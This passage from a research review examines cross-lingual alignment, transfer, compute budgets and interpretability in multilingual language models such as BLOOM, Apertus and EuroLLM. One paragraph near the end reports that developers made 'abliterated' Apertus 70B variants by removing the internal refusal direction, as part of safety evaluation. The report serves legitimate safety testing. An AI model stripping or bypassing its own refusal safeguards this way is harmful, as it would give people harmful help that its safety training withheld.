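BLOOMZ models are BLOOM models fine-tuned to follow instructions for tasks in many languages. GMM dominance rose from 0.21 to 0.84 in the smallest model, and Holmström and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can induce sharing in a small model. They add that the effect weakens with size, because GMM dominance rose by only 0.02 to 0.07 in the larger models.

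By contrast, ILO rose by 0.12 in the smallest model, from 0.25 to 0.37, and by 0.09 to 0.15 across all five sizes. So the neighbourhoods mixed somewhat more at every size, but the large change in the smallest model was mostly the collapse to two directions. Fine-tuning the same model only on English can produce a good part of that change. After training on English commonsense questions, its GMM dominance was 0.27 higher and its ILO only 0.04 higher.

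Instruction tuning hardly changed either score in Qwen3 or SmolLM3. These models started with higher scores, but their post-training also differed from BLOOMZ's, so it is unclear which of the two explains the difference.

### Alignment and transfer, across models and within them

Von Rad's correlation of 0.90 is compatible with Holmström's *Alignment without Transfer*, in which better tokenizers raised alignment but not transfer, partly because the two papers measure transfer differently. Von Rad's score compares a model's predictions with and without a second language in the training text, while Holmström's is accuracy in other languages on tasks learned in English. A model could do such tasks very well in French even if training on English had not improved its predictions of French text.

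Von Rad's team varied only the tokenizer, but the families Holmström's study compared differ in many ways at once. Alignment and accuracy can therefore rise together from one family to the next, even if raising alignment alone would not improve accuracy.

The same caution applies to a third kind of transfer, for which the evidence is also correlational. Here a model gets solved examples in one language and a question in another, without fine-tuning. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found that alignment between the two languages predicts success better than their linguistic similarity does, though how well it predicts success depends on the task and the model.

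Wilie and colleagues came closer to an intervention. When they fine-tuned multilingual models on mathematics problems in a single language, ILO fell in the early layers and the models got worse at mathematics in other languages. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning prevented the fall and improved the results in other languages. But freezing also preserved everything else the model had learned in those layers, so the experiment doesn't show that the mixing of neighbours improved the results.

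Researchers also cannot compare the two studies directly by computing Holmström's ILO on von Rad's models. The score requires neighbours from at least three other languages, and a bilingual model has only one other language, so all of von Rad's models would score zero. Researchers would have to lower the requirement to one language, or train models on more languages and vary only the tokenizer.

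## What is lost when research models are small or cover few languages?

Training models on more languages while varying only the tokenizer would help explain how alignment and transfer are related, but it takes a lot of computing. Von Rad's team used 4,330 hours on Nvidia GH200 processors and 2,930 on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips to train 39 models with about a billion parameters each. *Alignment without Transfer* cites the computing required as the reason for stopping at five languages. A sixth would have added at least nine models: two for each of the three tokenizers that cover many languages, and three for a new two-language tokenizer. Training every model with three random seeds would have raised the total number of runs from 39 to 117.

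### What a fixed budget buys

By a common estimate, training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training *R* such models takes about 6*NDR*. If the total number of operations is fixed, a team can train larger models, train for longer or train more models only by reducing at least one of the other two. By this estimate, von Rad's 39 models took at most 7 × 10²¹ operations. The table shows what else could have been trained with that many operations.

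| Use of the budget | Parameters per model | Tokens per model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Rad's experiment | 1 billion | up to 30 billion | 39 |
| Repeats of Körner's nine-language model | 1.7 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Single-language models like OpenEuroLLM's | 2.15 billion | 100 billion | 5 |
| A model the size of Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 146 billion | 1 |
| A model the size of Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 17 billion | 1 |

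The 8-billion-parameter model in the table would stop training before 210 billion tokens, the point at which the earliest available checkpoint of Apertus 8B was saved. By the same estimate, the original training runs used about 100 times this compute budget for Apertus 8B, about 900 times for Apertus 70B and about 77 times for Prelude.

Published processor-hours show similar gaps. Bergmanis and colleagues report about 1.5 million hours on AMD MI250X processors for TildeOpen, about 500 times as many as OpenEuroLLM used on the same type of processor for each of its single-language models (about 3,000). For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues measured 5,474 tokens per second per processor in the first stage of continued training, a rate that the 8B model could reach but the 70B could not. At that rate, the 8B model's additional 4 trillion tokens would have taken about 203,000 processor-hours, 28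 times the total for von Rad's 39 models.

Extra checkpoints add little work to training but a good deal to testing. Körner's team needed 1.44 million answers to test the 200 checkpoints of its nine-language model. Adding languages greatly increases the testing needed, because *n* languages form *n*(*n* − 1) combinations of input and output language. Going from nine to 18 languages would raise the number of combinations from 72 to 306.

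### Languages that compete for capacity

A model of a given size may get worse at each of its languages as developers add more. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality and attribute it to competition for the model's limited capacity. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of it so far, with 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The data covered more than 400 languages, and the researchers tested 48. To measure the curse, they used 120 runs on equal mixtures of 4 to 50 languages.

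They fitted the loss in a language with this formula:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in the language being tested. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages raises the loss unless the model grows. They estimated ψ at −0.04, which means that training on more languages slightly reduces the amount of text required in each one.

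From this, the team worked out how much to scale up a model so that adding languages doesn't make it worse at any of them. Four times as many languages require 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, so each language gets 32% less text. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

Von Rad's bilingual models each have a billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. By the formula, an eight-language model that predicts each language as well as they do would need 1.4 billion parameters and 82 billion tokens. Training it would take 3.8 times as much compute as training one bilingual model, while training four separate bilingual models would take four times as much. Combining the languages saves very little compute, but only the combined model lets researchers study how all eight interact.

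The formula is least reliable for languages with little text. Giving these languages an equal share of a large training run means repeating their text many times, which this part of the study doesn't account for. The formula also assumes equal shares, whereas the developers of most published models give English a far larger share than any other language. Applying it to the 1,811 languages of Apertus would mean extrapolating far beyond the 50 that Longpre's team tested.

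The measurements concern loss, so they can't settle whether limited capacity pushes languages to share neurons, as Riemenschneider and Frank proposed.

### Would larger models transfer more?

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages, with a different score from von Rad's. They asked how many tokens a bilingual model needs to match the loss that a single-language model reaches after *d* tokens:

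BTS = (2*d* − *d*bi) / *d*

Here *d*bi is the bilingual model's total number of tokens, half of them in the language being tested. The score is zero if the bilingual model needs as much text in that language as the single-language model. In models with 2 billion parameters and with *d* set to 42 billion tokens, the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. A score of zero would mean the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, but it needed about 94 billion when the scripts were the same and 100 billion when they were different. Longpre's team measured about 80 pairs directly and predicted the rest of a 38-by-38 table from fine-tuning experiments, so most of the scores are estimates.

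The ATLAS results and von Rad's make up for some of each other's weaknesses. With 38 languages, ATLAS could separate the effects of script and language family, and found that both mattered. But its tokenizer covered more than 400 languages and handled some poorly, which could have caused part of the gap between scripts. Von Rad's team had too few languages to separate script from other differences, but found that the gap remained with fairer tokenizers.

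Longpre and colleagues report that transfer scores improve steadily with model size. Von Rad's finding that better tokenizers raise alignment without raising transfer may therefore not hold for larger models. Von Rad's 39 models all had about a billion parameters, which may be too few for the languages to benefit from each other. Retraining the English–French and English–Arabic models at 3 billion parameters, with two of the tokenizers, would be a useful check.

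Teams with little computing power can also start from someone else's multilingual model. In the ATLAS experiments with 2-billion-parameter models, continuing to train a multilingual checkpoint on one language gave a lower loss than training from scratch for the first 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Von Rad's models, Körner's nine-language model and OpenEuroLLM's single-language models all stopped before that point. Starting from a multilingual checkpoint would probably have given their developers better models for the same money, but without the early training history they wanted to study.

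### Many languages in training, few in the tests

Even when a model covers many languages, interpretability researchers usually test only a few of them.

| Model or experiment | Languages in the training data | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, grammar features (Bayazit and colleagues) | 46 | 6 |
| BLOOM, measures of sharing (Holmström and colleagues) | 46 | 10 |
| Apertus 8B, concept patching (Körner and colleagues) | 1,811 | at most 11 |
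| ATLAS, loss (Longpre and colleagues) | over 400 | 48 |
| TildeOpen, errors marked by editors (Bergmanis and colleagues) | 34 | 2 |

Measuring loss requires only ordinary text that the model has not trained on, which is partly why ATLAS could cover so many languages. Researchers need translations to compare what a model does with the same meaning in two languages. Flores-200, a widely used collection of translated sentences, covers about 200 languages, so it lacks at least 1,600 of Apertus's languages.

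Word-level tests have even narrower coverage. For EuroLLM, Körner's team used 11 of the 13 languages in Multi-SimLex. Concept patching also requires pairs of concepts that don't share a word in any of the languages, because otherwise one answer could fit both. The team chose suitable pairs from a pool of 2,147 concepts. They had tried adding synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, to accept more correct answers. But BabelNet's synonyms for "acid" included street names for LSD, and its entries for languages such as Welsh and Swahili were less reliable. The added synonyms also left very few pairs with no words in common across the 11 languages, so the team dropped them and relied on native speakers to judge the answers.

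Native speakers can notice failures that don't show up in automatic scores. Xu and colleagues tested translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. Ministral 3 8B scored 32.7 on their automatic scale and Apertus 1.5 8B scored 62.2. Human raters gave Ministral 0 out of 100 and Apertus 77.1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the automatic scores would not guess that raters found Ministral's translations worthless. The team collected human ratings for 11 language pairs, recruiting annotators from among themselves and their professional contacts.

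Bergmanis and colleagues found a similar gap for Latvian. Gemma 2 had the best overall result on their five benchmarks, but two professional editors found almost ten errors per 100 words in its Latvian text, compared with fewer than one in TildeOpen's. The benchmarks mostly require a model to choose an answer, which it can do without being able to write good Latvian. The editors read only a few thousand words from each model, and only in Latvian and Estonian, so we don't know how the models compare in most of TildeOpen's other languages.

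This especially limits what we know about low-resource languages. Languages with good parallel tests tend to have plenty of training text, and a finding that holds for ten of them may fail for a language with a thousandth as much text. Körner's team did include three languages that EuroLLM had not trained on (Welsh, Swahili and Cantonese). The model translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin, but largely failed at the other two.

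### Models trained on a single language

Comparing a multilingual model with single-language ones shows which of its features depend on training on several languages. OpenEuroLLM and HPLT, a project that collects multilingual web text, jointly trained 38 single-language models using the same Llama-style architecture and Gemma 3's tokenizer. Training all 38 took about 114,000 processor-hours.

These monolingual models could provide a much-needed baseline for measures of sharing. If French and Finnish sentences have a CKA score of 0.65 in a multilingual model, a researcher could compute the same score between a French-only model and a Finnish-only one, using the same sentences. If that score were also 0.65, the multilingual model's score would reflect similarities between the texts or the architecture rather than anything the languages share inside one network. CKA works across separate models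 because it compares how sentences are arranged in each space. MEXA can't be used this way because it compares vectors directly, and separately trained models have different coordinate systems.

The models are better for comparing languages with each other than for comparing monolingual training with a particular multilingual model. Prelude, for example, has four times as many parameters and uses a different tokenizer, so a difference between it and the Finnish-only model may not come from the other languages in its training data. To isolate the effect of those languages, a team would have to train a multilingual model with the same recipe as the Finnish-only one. With 2.15 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, that would take only about another 3,000 processor-hours, though each language would make up a small part of the text.

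Goldfish is a set of single-language models covering 350 languages. It is unrelated to the Goldfish loss used for Apertus. Its models have at most 125 million parameters, which lets it include languages with only a few megabytes of text. These models help researchers study what a network can learn from so little text. They are much less useful for studying a shared middle stage, because Harrasse's team found one in 12-layer models but not in 4-layer ones.

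### Can an English-centred model stand in?

Researchers who accept models trained mainly on English have far more checkpoints and repeated runs to choose from. Olmo 2 7B, for example, has a checkpoint after about a billion tokens, far earlier than the first checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B and Apertus 8B. Models trained mainly on English also have some ability in other languages, because their data contains stray non-English text.

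Models trained mostly on English can do surprisingly well in other languages. Nezhurina's team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Nemotron-CC-HQ, a collection of mostly English web pages. *Open-sci and OpenEuroLLM release of reference models* (OpenEuroLLM, 2025) reports that the model beat EuroLLM-1.7B on translated versions of MMLU in several languages that EuroLLM's developers had deliberately included, even though EuroLLM's training used about four times as much compute. OpenEuroLLM takes this as evidence that dataset quality matters a great deal. However, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on these by recognising enough of a question to retrieve a fact it learned in English, and it may still be unable to write a correct paragraph in the language.

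The timing of changes in an English-centred model is a poor guide to their timing in multilingual models. Concept patching kept improving during Olmo 2's training but not during Apertus's, and Körner and colleagues suggest that Olmo 2 aligned its languages later because its training data only occasionally included text in languages other than English. If so, someone who studied only Olmo 2 might wrongly conclude that shared meanings need trillions of tokens to develop.

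English-centred models are more useful for comparison with multilingual ones. If a feature appears in both Olmo 2, which is English-centred, and Apertus, which is multilingual, it doesn't require large amounts of multilingual text. Researchers can also use English-centred models to develop a method on many closely spaced checkpoints before applying it to a multilingual model that has only a few.

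### Do findings from small models hold in larger ones?

Only some of the main findings have a counterpart in larger models.

| Finding | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| A concept averaged over several languages works in another | EuroLLM-1.7B | Also in Apertus 8B and Olmo 2 7B, and in finished models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Shared meanings become usable before translation is fully developed | Nine-language 1.7B model | Unknown, since Apertus 8B could already translate the test words at its first checkpoint |
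| Removing accidental translations harms translation | Loss of 7.4 BLEU points at 1 billion parameters | Loss of 1.8 points at 8 billion |
| Neighbouring tokens come from more languages (ILO) | 0.25 in BLOOM-560M | 0.40 in BLOOM-7.1B |
| Better tokenizers raise alignment but not transfer | Von Rad's 1-billion-parameter models | Unknown |

The replications of concept patching don't isolate the effect of size, because EuroLLM, Apertus and Olmo 2 also differ in their data. Körner and colleagues also patched all three models from layer 10 upward, although Apertus 8B and Olmo 2 7B have more layers than EuroLLM-1.7B. In EuroLLM, starting anywhere from layer 6 to layer 14 gave similar trends, while starting at layer 16 mostly failed. They considered layer 10 a safe choice for the deeper models, since patching from an early layer also replaces everything after it. The replications therefore show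 that patching works in the deeper models, but not at what depth the shared meanings form.

Briakou's team measured the effect of accidental translations in training data at two model sizes, and their results are the clearest reason not to extrapolate from small models. A larger model can evidently connect languages with less help from such translations, so an experiment on a small model may exaggerate how much any one source of data matters.

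Interpretability methods also need adjusting for larger models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) presents what it describes as the first sparse autoencoders trained on Apertus. These networks learn sparse features from a single layer, in this case layer 16 of the 8B model. Apertus features reached activations in the hundreds to thousands, compared with single digits in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so the researchers had to set a threshold of 100 for counting a feature as active. With one type of autoencoder, a typical feature was active on less than one token in a 32-token passage, leaving too few examples to evaluate many features. The autoencoders were also trained on the Pile, a mostly English corpus, so they may have missed features that matter mainly in other languages.

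### Work on models above 9 billion parameters

None of the studies of multilingual training described so far looked inside the checkpoints of a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Above that size, researchers have mostly used finished open-weight models. The logit-lens work on Llama-2 and the concept patching by Dumas's team both covered models with up to 70 billion parameters and found signs of a shared middle stage.

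*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that a text's script had the largest effect on which learned features are active in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, followed by its wording, language and meaning. The order stayed the same with 16 times as many features. Many features in this 27-billion-parameter model apparently respond to the form of a text, so a larger size doesn't by itself remove the separation between scripts. Without checkpoints, we can't tell whether that separation was greater earlier in training.

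Apertus 70B is the obvious model to study because its intermediate checkpoints are public, but little interpretability work on it has appeared. The interpretability section of the Apertus 1.5 report by Xu and colleagues presents a platform called Apertus Claritas and describes ablation experiments on translation in the 8B model, involving Galician and Afrikaans. The team did intervene on the 70B model for safety testing. They made "abliterated" versions of every release candidate by removing the direction in the model's internal vectors associated with refusing requests, so that evaluators could see what harmful help the model might give if someone undid its safety training. This shows that researchers can modify the internal states of a model this large, but it didn't test how the model handles languages.

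Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger Apertus 1.5 model is better suited to English-centred tasks and the smaller one to translation. They base this on a very hard translation test, on which the 8B model scored 1.32% and the 70B model 0.66%. The test has 911 texts, so the 8B model succeeded on 12 and the 70B model on 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 8B model also had twice as much continued training and an extra final alignment stage. The test therefore doesn't show that multilingual ability declines with size.

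### What small models can say about frontier systems

The developers of the most capable commercial models publish neither checkpoints nor training data, so researchers outside those companies have to extrapolate. They can be fairly confident that a frontier model represents some meanings in the same way across languages. Concept patching has worked in models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic found shared features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by intervening on it. Languages overlapped more in Haiku than in the smaller model Anthropic compared it with, which is consistent with ILO rising with model size in BLOOM.

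Numbers measured in small models are much harder to extrapolate to larger ones. The amount of text a model needs before it can translate, the share of neurons that two languages have in common and the layer at which their sentences align could all change with size. Researchers can extrapolate more safely by measuring the same quantity at three or four sizes trained on identical data, as they could with BLOOM's smaller models, and checking whether the trend predicts the next size up.

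Most of these studies also stop at the end of pretraining, while commercial developers go on to train their models to follow instructions and reason through problems. Holmström's team found that instruction tuning raised ILO in BLOOM but hardly changed it in Qwen3 or SmolLM3. Apertus 1.5 would allow a more direct test, because Xu and colleagues have published copies of both the 8B and the 70B model after continued pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Running the same concept-patching test on all six copies and comparing those of the same size would show what each stage of post-training did to the shared meanings. Comparisons between the two sizes would be harder to interpret because the models had different amounts of continued training.
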